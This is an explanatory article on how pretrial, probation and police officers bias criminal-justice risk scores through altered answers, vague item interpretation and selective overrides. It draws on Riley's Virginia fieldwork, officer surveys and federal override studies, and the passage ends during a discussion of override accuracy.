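# How human operators bias automated risk scores: changed inputs, selective overrides and the audits that detect them

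## From arrest or emergency call to risk level: the steps and the people at each

A risk assessment tool in criminal justice is a fixed list of questions about a person, with a rule for turning the answers into an estimate of what may happen next, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or another assault. Courts consult these tools when deciding whom to release before trial, probation services when deciding how closely to supervise someone, and police forces when deciding which victims of domestic abuse need protection most urgently. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of more than 200 such tools worldwide. Many are simple points systems that an officer could add up on paper, while others are statistical models built by computer from past cases.

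People supply much of the input to an automated risk score and act on the result. An operator is anyone who does either, such as a pretrial officer (who interviews defendants and reports on them to the court), a probation officer, a police officer or a judge. Each question or factor in a tool is an item. Operators can bias the outcome by changing the answer to an item before the tool produces its result, or by departing from the result for some people but not others.

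### One arrest, step by step

Suppose police in an American county arrest a man for theft. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around the US pretrial system and observed eight jurisdictions. Her account shows how many people handle a case like this before a judge sees it.

An arrest starts the process, and the arresting officer influences the result by choosing the charge, which many tools count. The next input is the official record of earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which state and local agencies hold. This is the most reliable part of the process, but someone still has to translate the record into the tool's terms. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a US points tool, needs no interview. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the organisation that supports the tool, lists nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal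 history. One factor is whether the current offence is violent. According to *PSA Scoring Grids*, from NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, a violent current offence adds 2 points toward a "violence flag" (3 if the person is 20 or younger), and 4 points trigger the flag. But local criminal codes do not divide neatly into violent and non-violent offences. A rural pretrial manager told Riley that counties in her state interpreted the same factors differently, after a state agency had told them to use the software's fields in whatever way made most sense to them.

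If the tool needs an interview, a pretrial officer has to meet the man in jail, and jail staff have to bring him. In Virginia, pretrial officers told Riley that some jail staff described the interview in a way that put people off, and they suspected others of reporting refusals that never happened, to save themselves the work. Without an interview there is no score, and judges may take the gap as a sign that the defendant would not cooperate. The pretrial officer can also decide that someone is too drunk or too hostile to interview. Once the conversation starts, the officer chooses how to put a question, whether to follow up a vague reply, and what to write down. (For the writing down, probation officers in England and Wales now have an AI transcription tool, Justice Transcribe, which the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* describes.)

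The officer then uses the conversation to fill in the answers, and the software adds up the points to get a score. The score falls into a category, usually low, medium or high, which is the risk level. A local policy table translates the level into a recommendation. The table for Virginia's pretrial tool, for instance, combines the risk level with the type of charge. Whoever writes the table can change the recommendations for all medium-risk defendants at once. In some places the pretrial officer can override the table's recommendation by making a different one, and the judge, who makes the decision, can override it too.

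### Points, weights and cut-offs

In a points tool each item has a weight *w*, and each possible answer has a value *x*. The score is the sum of the products:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For a yes/no item, *x* is 1 or 0, so the weight is the number of points that a "yes" adds. Hamilton, in *How Risk Scores Are Built*, distinguishes tools that weight every item equally from tools that weight each item by how strongly it is associated with the outcome. Cut-off values then divide the scores into risk levels. Kent and colleagues consider any cut-off ultimately arbitrary, because people with 29 and 30 points have almost the same risk even if one is labeled "low" and the other "medium".

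Under this formula, an operator who changes one answer changes the score by the item's weight times the change in *x*. The risk level changes only if the score crosses a cut-off.

The University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pre-Trial Tool* (2015) is short enough to score by hand. Its seven items add up to a score from 0 to 9, where 0 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 5 is moderate and 6 or more is high. The developers report that 5% of the low group, 18% of the moderate group and about 30% of the high group missed court or had a new arrest. Three are record items, which an officer can answer from an official record: age at first arrest, recent warrants for failure to appear, and earlier jail terms. Together they carry 4 points. The other 5 points come from employment, stable housing, recent drug use and severe drug problems. These are judgement items because the answers rest largely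 on the interview and how the officer interprets it, though records can help. A defendant with one point from the record items can therefore score anywhere from 1 to 6, so the interview alone can put him in any of the three levels.

The scoring guide leaves room for judgment here. Someone who works intermittently gets 0 points for employment if the income covers expenses all year, but someone whose hours are inconsistent from week to week gets 2, and a casual building worker could fit both descriptions. The general rule is to accept the defendant's account unless records directly contradict it. Self-employment is an exception. If the officer cannot verify it in time, the defendant gets 2 points, the same as someone with no job. Scoring can be ambiguous even for an item taken from records, since a first arrest at exactly age 32 earns no point on the score sheet but one point in the guide.

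### An invented tool

A smaller tool, invented for illustration, shows the arithmetic more simply. It rates 0 to 2 points as low risk, 3 to 4 as medium and 5 or more as high. The man from the theft case has 3 undisputed points from record items. The two remaining items require judgement. "Unemployed" adds 1 point and "history of drug abuse" adds 2.

| Unemployed? | History of drug abuse? | Score | Risk level |
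| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 3 | Medium |
| Yes | No | 4 | Medium |
| No | Yes | 5 | High |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | High |

His record is the same in every row, so the two judgement items determine whether he is rated medium or high. The drug item takes him over the cut-off whether or not he has a job, while unemployment alone leaves him at 4.

If a person has 4 points from the record, either item is enough to make the risk level high. If the record gives 2 points, the four possible pairs of answers bring the total to 2, 3, 4 or 5, which covers all three risk levels. If the record gives 5 or more, the officer's answers on these items cannot change the level. An operator who wants a particular result therefore has the most to gain from changing an answer when the score is near a cut-off, and an honest mistake also does the most harm there.

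### When a model or an officer sets the level

Machine-learned models replace the points table with patterns that software finds in past cases. HART, which Durham Constabulary in England used from 2018 to 2021, was a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases through a series of splits. Kent and colleagues also class COMPAS, a proprietary US tool, as a machine-learned model. They contrast both tools with OASys, which the prison and probation services in England and Wales use. OASys relies on simpler regression models, and practitioners combine its scores with their own judgement.

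In a random forest, the effect of an answer depends on the rest of the person's file. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" might affect the result a great deal for one person and not at all for another. This makes it harder for an operator to steer the result, and harder for anyone else to work out what a changed answer did.

The model still uses whatever the operator enters. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a description of DARAT, a random forest for grading domestic-abuse cases, while it was in development and not yet used for decisions. They planned to combine what the first officer entered with police records on the people involved, and to show the resulting grade to the supervisor who sets the final level. The risks they listed included inaccurate input, records skewed because officers had spent less time with some groups than others, and deliberate manipulation through false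 data. They proposed to counter manipulation by keeping the model's details from becoming easily available, and to reduce inaccurate input through better entry screens and automatic data cleaning. Secrecy may make it harder for an officer to aim for a particular grade, and cleaning can catch impossible values, but neither will catch a plausible but wrong answer.

Under structured professional judgement, an officer uses a questionnaire but chooses the risk level. For emergency calls about domestic abuse in England, the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, advises in *Risks and vulnerabilities* that the attending officer should treat the case as high-risk until it is assessed. The officer checks police databases, questions the victim, usually at the scene, and chooses a level. DARA, the recommended questionnaire for this first assessment, has 18 questions. The College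 told the press that officers cannot score it and must use professional judgement to choose standard, medium or high. An older version of the guidance, *Risk and vulnerability*, also warned forces against grading solely on the number of "yes" answers.

A specialist may later make a second assessment, sometimes with the older DASH questionnaire, and high-risk cases should go to a conference of local agencies that draws up a safety plan. But some forces pass a case to a specialist only if the first officer's risk level is high enough, so a case rated lower may never get a second assessment. No formula connects the answers to the level, so the officer can assign any level without changing an answer.

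In Spain's VioGén system, a police officer marks each indicator as present or not present and the system assigns one of five risk levels, according to the Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. The officer influences the level mainly through these answers. Higher levels brought more protection, such as regular patrols past the home, access to a shelter and monitoring of the abuser, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

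### Four explanations for one result

Suppose the court's database in the invented county shows only that the man's final risk level was high. He had told the pretrial officer that he took pills for a few months when he was nineteen, ten years before the arrest. Several different things could have led to that result.

The officer may have made an honest error by clicking the wrong box or mixing up two files. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit scoring by hand to avoid human error, which prevents mistakes in addition but not in the answers the officer enters.

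Differences in interpretation would produce the same result. If the manual puts no time limit on "history of drug abuse", two officers can sincerely disagree about whether to count a few months of abuse ten years ago, and neither answer would be a misreport.

A deliberate change looks the same in the database as a sincere answer. For example, an officer might think an episode too minor to count but enter "yes" anyway because the total was lower than the officer wanted. The officer who described deliberate changes to Riley made them in the defendant's favour. When a defendant was close to being recommended for release, this officer would go back and change answers to see whether the result changed, and sometimes kept the better result if it seemed legitimate.

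Finally, the officer may have used legitimate discretion, the freedom that the rules allow. In that case the answer on the form is "no" and the score is 3, but the officer openly recommends treating the man as high risk and gives a reason. The Ohio form has a line for this, with a note that the offence alone should not be the basis. Kent and colleagues would reserve overrides for circumstances that the tool does not capture, and would require a documented justification. By that standard, the man's drug history would be a poor reason, since the tool already includes a question about it.

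An altered answer is a recorded answer that differs from what the operator heard or could have found, whether from intent, habit or haste. The term covers both honest errors and deliberate alterations, but not sincere readings of a vague item or open overrides. Habit is hard to classify as an honest error or a deliberate alteration, because an officer who has stopped asking about work and enters "unemployed" by default is not aiming at any result, but is not making a slip either.

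Bias here means that the same facts systematically lead to different answers, levels or decisions for comparable people. Errors that affect everyone equally are noise. Bias does not require intent. If officers rush their interviews with one group, that group's files will contain more honest errors. Officers may also, in good faith, count familiar kinds of work as "employed" more readily than other kinds. Overrides are selective when operators use their discretion more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another with the same score.

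An alteration can also help the person being assessed. An officer who quietly enters "no" on the drug item for a likeable defendant helps him, and leaves a comparable but less likeable defendant one level higher. A lower level benefits a defendant before trial, but at a domestic-abuse call it can deprive the victim of a specialist's attention and the protection that comes with it.

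## Pretrial officers: answers changed before the judge sees the score

The best evidence that pretrial officers alter answers comes from Riley's fieldwork, most of which took place in Virginia. She first interviewed 26 supervisors and data analysts in 11 states by video. Sixteen worked in places that had won MacArthur Foundation grants to reduce jail populations and had named risk assessment as part of the plan. She found the other ten through people she had already met. She learned that places with the same tool could run it very differently, so for the second stage she chose a state with as few internal differences as possible.

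All 35 of Virginia's pretrial agencies used the same tool and case-management system under one state department, so differences in questionnaire or software could not explain why two officers there treated similar defendants differently. Riley contacted every agency and spoke to staff at 22. Her 48 Virginia interviews were with 29 officers and supervisors, 16 public defenders, a judge, a state employee and a bail-fund activist. On site visits, she followed officers at work, attended bail hearings and went into two jails.

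### How Virginia's tool reaches a recommendation

The tool is a points system with eight items (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) Instruction Manual*, 2021). Each item's weight reflects how strongly it predicted a missed court date or a new arrest.

| Item | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Current charge is a drug, theft or fraud felony | 3 |
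| Under active supervision (such as probation) when arrested | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 2 |
| Any adult conviction for a jailable offence | 2 |
| History of drug abuse | 2 |
| Two or more failures to appear in court | 1 |
| Two or more violent convictions | 1 |
| Unemployed when arrested | 1 |

Employment and drug abuse are judgement items, together worth 3 of the 14 points. The other six are record items. The software sorts the total into six levels. Level 1 is 0 to 2 points, levels 2 to 5 cover two points each, and level 6 is 11 or more. The state's policy grid, called the Praxis, then recommends release or detention and a degree of supervision.

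The grid's recommendation depends heavily on the charge. It recommends detention only at level 6 for a non-violent offence or drink-driving, from level 5 for a violent misdemeanour, and from level 3 for a violent felony or a firearm offence. A defendant who scores 10, 8 or 4, respectively, is therefore one point away from having "release" changed to "detain".

The levels are so narrow that a "yes" on the drug item nearly always moves the defendant up one level. The exceptions are defendants whose other items add up to 0 or to at least 11. The recommendation is often still release, but with stricter supervision. For example, someone charged with a non-violent felony who goes from level 3 to level 4 has to meet an officer every other week instead of once a month.

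### Interviews that never take place

The tool needs an interview. If there isn't one, the officer picks a reason from a list in the software: the defendant declined, behaved in a way that made an interview impossible, was too intoxicated, or was released on bond first. The officer can also choose "other" and write an explanation.

A recorded answer of "declined" is often second-hand, because jail staff carry the interview offer to the defendant and bring back the answer. In one jurisdiction, officers told Riley that jail staff sometimes failed to pass on the offer. A pretrial manager raised the problem with his sheriff but eventually gave up. The sheriff's office was far from the jail, so supervisors could not check the refusals that staff reported. The pretrial agency could not insist, since its officers need the jail's help to interview anyone.

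A false refusal adds no points, but it can hurt the defendant much as an unfavourable answer does, because judges may hold it against them. It also leaves the defendant out of any later analysis of scores, so comparing two groups' scores would not reveal whether jail staff failed to fetch one group more often than the other. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

The interview requirement clearly left people out. By April 2024, three Virginia agencies had switched to the interview-free PSA. While using the old tool, they had not assessed everyone eligible, but in fiscal year 2025 they assessed nearly 100%, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025). Some of the people they used to miss will have genuinely refused, and the report does not give a count of false refusals.

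In fiscal year 2025, officers still used the old tool in about 36,700 of the state's 42,270 pretrial investigations. The department expects the whole state to switch to the new one by the end of 2028. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526*, approved in April 2026, replaces officers' duty to "investigate and interview" defendants with a duty to conduct a risk assessment, and makes interviews optional.

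### What counts as a job, or as a history of drug abuse

One officer told Riley that a defendant had to work 20 hours a week to count as employed. He did not care about tax forms, because he thought the item was meant to measure whether the person's time had some structure. When she visited his office, one of his colleagues told her that the threshold was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count.

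The manual's threshold is 20 hours, so the colleague was wrong about that. His view on odd jobs was more defensible, because the work also has to be regular and consistent, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a string of odd jobs qualifies.

A hypothetical man is arrested for illegally carrying a concealed gun. He has one old conviction and another charge pending, which gives him 4 points, and he works 25 hours a week at a car wash. If one officer enters "employed", the score stays at 4 and the grid recommends release with weekly meetings. If another enters "none", the score rises to 5 and the grid recommends detention. The second entry counts as an altered answer because it contradicts a clear rule, but it is an honest error, and the officer may not know that a colleague would have answered differently.

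The drug item is defined more loosely. Riley quotes wording that appears in the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services manual (2018), which listed signs such as repeated use, drug convictions and past treatment without limiting how far back officers should look. One officer wanted hard evidence: counselling, a conviction or a positive test under supervision. Another, in a different jurisdiction, relied entirely on conversation. She had learned to follow up vague replies, because "a while" might mean two or three years to an officer and three days to someone with an addiction.

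A heavy user who has never had treatment or a conviction could get a "no" from the first officer and a "yes" from the second. Someone convicted fifteen years ago who has stopped using drugs could get the reverse. Both officers could defend their answers from the manual, so they would be interpreting the question differently rather than altering answers. This could still produce bias, because an officer who looks for convictions will more often find a drug history in people from heavily policed neighbourhoods, even if drug use is no more common there.

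By 2021 the department had tightened the definition. The new version required persistent and chronic use, excluded marijuana, and specified more than one drug conviction, where the older list had mentioned convictions without giving a number. The definition still set no time limit on past abuse or treatment.

Switching to the PSA removes both of these items, but someone still has to decide which local offences are violent. The rural manager who complained to Riley about inconsistent data entry said that some counties in her state received finished scores from the state, others received the factor values and calculated the scores themselves, and others got raw data and did everything, with little guidance. If one county classes an offence as violent and the next does not, this affects everyone who faces that charge or has it on their record. Comparing officers within a county would not reveal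 the problem, because it does not depend on which officer is on duty.

### Trying the answers again

Only one of the officers Riley quotes described changing answers on purpose. This officer tried different answers about employment and drug abuse in borderline cases and found that the recommendation usually stayed the same.

Virginia's grid suggests why. The two items together can add at most 3 points. For a non-violent charge, they can change the recommendation only if the record items already total 8 to 10 points, which takes a substantial record. For a violent felony or a firearm offence, the range is 2 to 4 points, which a single earlier conviction is enough to reach. An officer who tries out different answers will therefore see them change the recommendation most often in cases with the most serious charges.

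The officer chooses which cases get a second look and knows the result of each answer before settling on one. Each change may be defensible, since the items are vague, the first answer may have been hasty, and a borderline case deserves a second look. But an officer may still give sympathetic defendants more second looks than others with the same facts. Riley's interview does not show whether this officer did that.

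### The 15 percent limit and how officers get round it

Virginia's officers can also disagree with the grid openly. They select release, detention or no recommendation, and the software compares their choice with the grid's recommendation. If the two differ, the officer must give the court a written reason.

Riley describes a state rule that officers may override no more than 15% of recommendations. But in the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services manual, the rule applies to agencies, each of which must agree with the grid at least 85% of the time. In an agency of four officers with equal caseloads, one could therefore override 60% of the recommendations in their own cases if the other three never overrode any. Officers' habits vary widely. One told Riley that nobody should override the tool, while an officer in a neighbouring jurisdiction did it so often that the state questioned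 him, though it never penalised him.

The agreement rate also doesn't count changed answers. Suppose the man with the gun charge is out of work, so the grid recommends detention, but his officer wants him released. If the officer overrides the grid, the override counts toward the agency's limit. If the officer enters "employed" instead, the grid recommends release and the software records agreement. An officer in an agency near its limit therefore has a reason to change the answer rather than override the grid, although nobody Riley quotes gave the limit as a motive for changing an answer.

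Officers did describe writing to the judge. The form has a box for mitigating and aggravating considerations, meant for facts that the items miss. The manual's examples include a conviction from 20 years ago and a defendant with no history of drug abuse but a long history of alcohol abuse. The drug item expressly excludes alcohol, so an officer can use the box to tell the judge about something the designers kept out of the score. An officer can agree with the grid, leaving the agency's agreement rate unchanged, and still give the judge reasons to do the opposite. This breaks no rule, and some of what officers write is information a judge should have.

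Elsewhere, staff who could not formally override the score found other ways to put their views to judges. One participant described a head of pretrial services who went to the district judges' meetings, brought them cake, and got narratives written by her supervisors included in the case papers. The participant did not think these narratives had any basis in science or best practice. Even in Kentucky, which calculates PSA scores centrally, officers write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug or alcohol history, and can choose what to emphasise.

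### Which routes leave a trace

Riley uses "override" for all of these behaviours, including changed answers, and describes them by four attributes. Formality is how far rules, policies or conventions govern the behaviour. Traceability is whether a record of it exists and identifies a particular officer. Observability is who can see it, such as judges or the public. Enforceability is whether it violates an explicit rule. She chose these four because they seemed to guide what officers did. The attributes do not cover an officer's motive or whether the defendant gains or loses.

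The table applies her definitions to each route. The entries are inferences from her interviews and Virginia's manual, not her own ratings.

| Route | Formality | Traceability | Observability | Enforceability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal override | High | Reason and officer on file | Court sees it | Agency-wide limit |
| Written narrative | Some: the form has a box for it | Text stays in the report | Court sees it | No limit to break |
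| False report of a refusal | None | "Declined" on file, with no proof | Jail staff only | Clearly improper, but pretrial managers cannot discipline jail staff |
| "Employed" read as 30 hours | None | Answer on file, reasoning not | Court sees only the answer | Breaks the 20-hour rule |
| Officer's own test for drug abuse | Some: the manual allows discretion | Answer on file, test not | Court sees only the answer | Little to break |
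| Answers re-entered to see the result | None | Final answer on file; earlier ones only if the software logs them | Court sees only the final answer | Hard to enforce if the item is vague |
| Local labelling of offences as violent | Varies by county | Only if the county writes its rule down | Court sees only the result | No common rule in the state Riley's manager described |

The state has put its numerical limit on the behaviour that was already easiest to see. Stricter enforcement would not affect the other routes, except perhaps by encouraging officers to use them. A precise definition helps more with interpretation. Because the manual gives a number, an auditor who knew the defendant's hours could show that the 30-hour officer was wrong. An auditor could not settle most disagreements about drug abuse this way.

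### Why officers do it

The officers who spoke to Riley mostly explained why they overrode the tool, and said less about why they would change an answer. Many were afraid of blame. People facing rape or child sex charges often have no criminal record, so they score low and the tool recommends release. One officer always recommended against bond in rape cases because the person might go on to rape someone else. This officer preferred to override the computer and "let the judge override me", so that any blame would fall on the judge. Another would not recommend bond for people accused of child sex offences because of how it would look. One agency printed a disclaimer on every report that the recommendation came from the software and was not the opinion of any staff member. The agency added the disclaimer after prosecutors made officers feel personally responsible for the tool's recommendations.

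Others were worried about the defendant. One officer described a homeless daily heroin user with no job, friends or family, who she expected would end up back in jail or dead if released. The tool estimates the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest, but she also considered the danger to the defendant, so she recommended detention. Riley points out that another officer with the same concern might recommend release with drug counselling. An officer's good intentions alone therefore don't predict whether an override will favour detention or release.

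Sometimes the officer felt there was too little information. One officer had a defendant with a first arrest for arson and no history. The officer accepted the recommendation to release but added a supervised plan with a local services agency.

These motives could also lead someone to change an answer. Riley's interviews do not establish that this happened, but they do suggest a possible source of selective overrides. If officers give more weight to how a charge looks or to the risk of an overdose for some groups of defendants than for others, they could unintentionally treat people with the same score differently.

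### How common it is, and whether it differs by race

Interviews with 29 officers and supervisors in one state, plus a wider group elsewhere, can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. All the participants had agreed to talk, and people may understate conduct that could get them into trouble. Riley concludes that risk tools are unlikely to guarantee racial equity. Her evidence supports that, since she found several ways unequal treatment can enter the process, but she did not measure whether officers answered the items differently for Black and white defendants.

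In September 2024, Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *Evidence Over Imitation* that they knew of no attempt to find out whether pretrial staff score these tools accurately and consistently. They called research on whether officers agree with each other "slim to nonexistent", and no later study appears to have filled the gap. They also noted that officers often have high caseloads and little time before the first hearing, which makes honest errors likely.

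The closest figures come from the federal courts, where pretrial officers interview defendants, complete a risk tool and recommend release or detention. Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp analysed about 150,000 cases in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Pretrial Detention Recommendations to Shape Policy Reform* (2022) and found that officers were 34% more likely to recommend detention for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was widest in ambiguous cases where officers had the most discretion, including those of people with little or no criminal record.

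A companion article by the same researchers in Federal Probation's *Special Issue on Addressing Disparity in Community Corrections* (2022) gives the underlying rates as 62% and 46%. It attributes 79% of the disparity to structural factors, such as pretrial policy's emphasis on criminal history, and much less to officers' personal bias. Judges' decisions matched the recommendations in 87% of cases, so officers' recommendations matter a great deal, although judges may often have reached the same view independently.

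The evidence so far concerns recommendations. Black defendants in the federal data also had higher average risk scores, at 8.3 against 6.6. Differences in criminal history could explain the gap. But if officers also answered judgement items more harshly for Black defendants, those answers would raise the scores, and an analysis that adjusts for risk scores would treat the increase as a real difference in risk.

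*Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, a 2024 study of more than 650,000 cases, found that racial disparity in detention recommendations fell by 75% between 2004 and 2024, with a lasting drop after the federal tool came into full use in 2011. The tool may well have made recommendations fairer, although other changes over those twenty years could have contributed. The trend in recommendations cannot show whether officers' answers also became fairer, or whether some of the disparity moved into the scores.

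## Probation officers: answers scored toward a chosen level, and levels overridden

A probation officer who scores someone's risk may then supervise that person for years, whereas a pretrial officer passes the score to a judge and moves on to the next case. The risk level helps determine how often the probation officer must see the person and which treatment the person can get. Probation officers therefore have more reasons than pretrial officers to want a particular level, and some of those reasons favour a low one.

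Their tools also leave more to interpretation. Many probation services use a version of the Level of Service Inventory (LSI), a points system from Canada. Tools of this kind cover both past convictions and circumstances that can change, such as employment, friends and family relationships, as Silva-Roy explains in *A Study on the Impact of Actuarial Assessment Tools on Probation Practices* (2020). Officers have to use their judgement to score many of these circumstances, such as whether someone's friends are a bad influence. Ontario's version, the LSI-OR, has five levels from very low to very high. An officer who disagrees with the level can override it in either direction but has to justify the change.

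### How many officers alter answers

In an early Canadian study, *Negotiated Risk* (2009), Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull found that practitioners embraced risk tools in some ways and resisted them in others. Officers thought the tools made assessments more uniform and decisions easier to defend, especially in high-profile cases. An officer who values the score as a defence has a motive to make it agree with his own view, since an override would record the disagreement under his name. Ballucci's *Subverting and Negotiating Risk Assessment* (2012) found that probation officers and custody staff who applied the LSI to girls in an open-custody facility subverted the tool while also using it to shift responsibility away from themselves. Qualitative studies like these explain how officers work around a tool, but they can't show how many do.

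Miller and Maloney (2013), in *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, used a national survey of frontline community corrections staff in the US, concentrating on those who had to complete a tool and base decisions on it. They applied latent class analysis, which sorts people into types by their pattern of answers. About half the tool users were "substantive" compliers, who completed the tool carefully and honestly and tended to use the result. The others were "formal" compliers, who filled in the form but often made decisions that did not match the result. Some formal compliers also manipulated the information they entered.

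The formal group could include officers who answered every item honestly and then ignored the result, so this finding does not show that half of officers alter answers. An officer who is free to ignore the result has little reason to alter anything. *Misalignment in Supervision*, a study by Danielle Rudes and her colleagues, seems to describe offices where officers had this freedom. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, all the probation officers in the study filled in the tool routinely but did not link the scores to their decisions. They also administered it in different ways, so two officers might well have recorded different answers for the same person. Deliberate alteration makes more sense where the level is binding and changing it openly takes effort.

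For the second survey, *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools*, Schaefer and Williamson (2018) emailed 125 probation and parole staff in Australia and got 75 replies. In Colorado Probation's summary, 25% of respondents admitted minimising, exaggerating or manipulating assessment information, and about 33% admitted completing assessments carelessly. More than half had made decisions that were stricter or more lenient than the tool recommended.

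A quarter of 75 people is about 19, and chance alone could easily move a figure from a sample this small by ten percentage points either way. The 50 people who did not reply add more uncertainty. The share among all 125 would be about 15% if none of the 50 had ever manipulated an answer, and about 55% if all 50 had. The survey was openly about compliance, so staff who had manipulated answers may have been less likely to reply, and those who did may have understated what they do. The figure also combines minimising with exaggerating, so it doesn't show whether the changes mostly helped or hurt the people being assessed.

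The careless third also matters, because answers altered through haste may well outnumber those altered deliberately. Neither survey tested whether officers took less care with some groups than with others.

There appears to be no newer survey of probation officers on these questions, so the best figures are at least eight years old and come from two countries with different services. They show that a sizeable minority of officers will admit to altering answers, but they aren't enough to give a precise rate for any one service today.

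### Reasons to want a higher or lower level

The most obvious reason for an officer to score someone low is to reduce their own workload. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) counted US federal officers' contacts with the people they supervised and with others who knew them, such as employers and relatives. Officers averaged 1.1 contacts a month for a person at the lowest risk level and 3.3 for a person at the highest. Schaefer and Williamson point out that rising caseloads may also stop officers from completing assessments as designed, which would produce hasty answers rather than strategic ones.

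But officers may also raise a level because of workload. Some federal officers justified moving people to a higher level by citing electronic location monitoring or the collection of fines, which take up an officer's time but don't make a new offence more likely. They seem to have used the risk level to record how much work a case involved. If an agency allocates staff by risk level, its officers have a reason to raise a person's level whether or not they think that person is dangerous.

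An officer who meets a low-scoring person with a serious drug problem may conclude that scoring them higher is the quickest way to get them help. The federal probation service paid for treatment for 10% of people who scored low and stayed at that level, against 49% of those at the highest level, though much of this gap reflects greater need among people with high scores. *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, guidance from the LSI's publisher, MHS, advises officers to record and treat the need but leave the risk score alone.

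An officer who cares mainly about avoiding blame will prefer a level that is too high to one that is too low. If someone at the lowest level commits a serious offence, people will ask why the officer rated him low, but nobody is likely to investigate why an officer gave the highest level to someone who didn't reoffend. Altering an answer protects the officer better than an override does, because the level looks as though it came from the tool.

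Burnout doesn't obviously push scores up or down, but Schaefer and Williamson found that emotionally exhausted staff were 2.5 times as likely to use the tools improperly. Staff who had come to see the people they supervised impersonally also complied less, as did longer-serving senior case managers. The odds of manipulating data were almost halved among staff with a sense of personal accomplishment, but they were also more likely to decide what a person needed without consulting the assessment. All these associations are uncertain because the survey had only 75 replies, and a single survey can't show whether exhaustion causes misuse or both come from working in a badly run office.

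The American survey suggests that management affects compliance. Compliance was higher among officers who believed in the tools, were trained and monitored, and felt that their agency treated its staff fairly. An officer who thinks the tool's scores are wrong will probably keep looking for ways around it, even if every case is audited.

### The federal override rules

The designers of these tools expected officers to disagree with the scores. *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of overrides for convicted adults, traces overrides to Andrews and colleagues, who in 1990 proposed adding one to the LSI as a compromise between strict scoring and unstructured judgement.

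The US federal version of this arrangement is the best documented. Since the early 2010s, federal probation officers have used the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a points system with 15 scored factors covering criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes to supervision. Totals range from 0 to 18, where 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 9 is low/moderate, 10 to 12 is moderate and 13 or more is high.

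When Cohen and his co-authors studied overrides, the rules let officers move the level in either direction, but overrides were supposed to be relatively rare. Officers could make a "policy override" for four kinds of people: those with sex offence convictions, a pattern of persistent violence, or severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. For any other reason, an officer could make a "discretionary override" but had to write a full justification. A supervisor had to approve both kinds.

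In the 2016 study, Cohen and colleagues examined 58,524 first assessments from 2012 and 2013. Officers overrode 9.4% of them, and only 2% of these overrides lowered the risk level. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covered 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the level for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of these overrides raised it.

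Sex offences account for much of the overriding. In the earlier data, officers overrode the level for 77% of people whose main conviction was a sex offence. In the later data, 93% of the people with a sex offence override went to the highest level, including most of those who had scored low. The policy encouraged this by recommending that officers start people with sex offences at the highest level while they investigated, then move down those who did not belong there. Both studies looked at first assessments, so they would not show later moves to a lower level. The judiciary has since changed the policy, and officers now complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a level.

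Discretionary overrides were usually smaller. About three-quarters of the low-risk people who received one went up a single level. The most common reason was substance abuse, which officers cited in 25% of the cases the researchers could classify, followed by mental health problems (14%), violent history (12%) and evidence of noncompliance (12%).

More than half of all the reasons concerned something the PCRA already measures. If an officer raises the level because of a drug problem that has already added to the score, the problem counts twice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officers may do this because they think the tool gives such problems too little weight. They could be right about a particular person, since one point for drug use can't distinguish a mild problem from a severe one. If so, the people they move up should have more arrests than others who started at the same level.

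An officer who wants a small change near a cut-off could avoid the override rules by altering an answer instead. A person with 5 points is one point short of the next level, so a single altered answer could raise the level without the written justification and supervisor's approval that an override requires. Moving someone from low to high takes at least 8 points out of 18, which would mean altering much of the form, so an officer who wants a change that large needs an override. The federal figures include only overrides, not altered answers.

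### What overrides do to prediction

The 2016 study compared people whom officers had moved to the highest level with people who had the same original level and stayed at it. The table shows average contacts per month and arrest rates over the 12 months after assessment.

| Original level | Contacts, no override | Contacts, moved to high | New arrest, no override | New arrest, moved to high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
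| Low | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 2.5 | 3.7 | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 3.3 | – | 32.0% | – |

Officers treated the people they moved up as high-risk, contacting them nearly as often as people who had scored high, or more often. But the people moved up were arrested at almost the same rate as those who started at the same level and stayed there, both overall and for violent offences, which included sexual assault. Among low-risk people, the violent arrest rate was 0.6% whether or not officers moved them to the highest level.

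A year of follow-up can miss rare offences, and arrests miss offences that nobody reports. Even so, officers did not seem to be identifying people whose risk was much higher than the PCRA indicated, unless the extra supervision lowered their arrest rate enough to hide the difference.

The 2020 study measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Among the 27,480 people with overrides, the AUC for arrests within two years was 0.67 using the original levels and 0.56 using the levels after the override.

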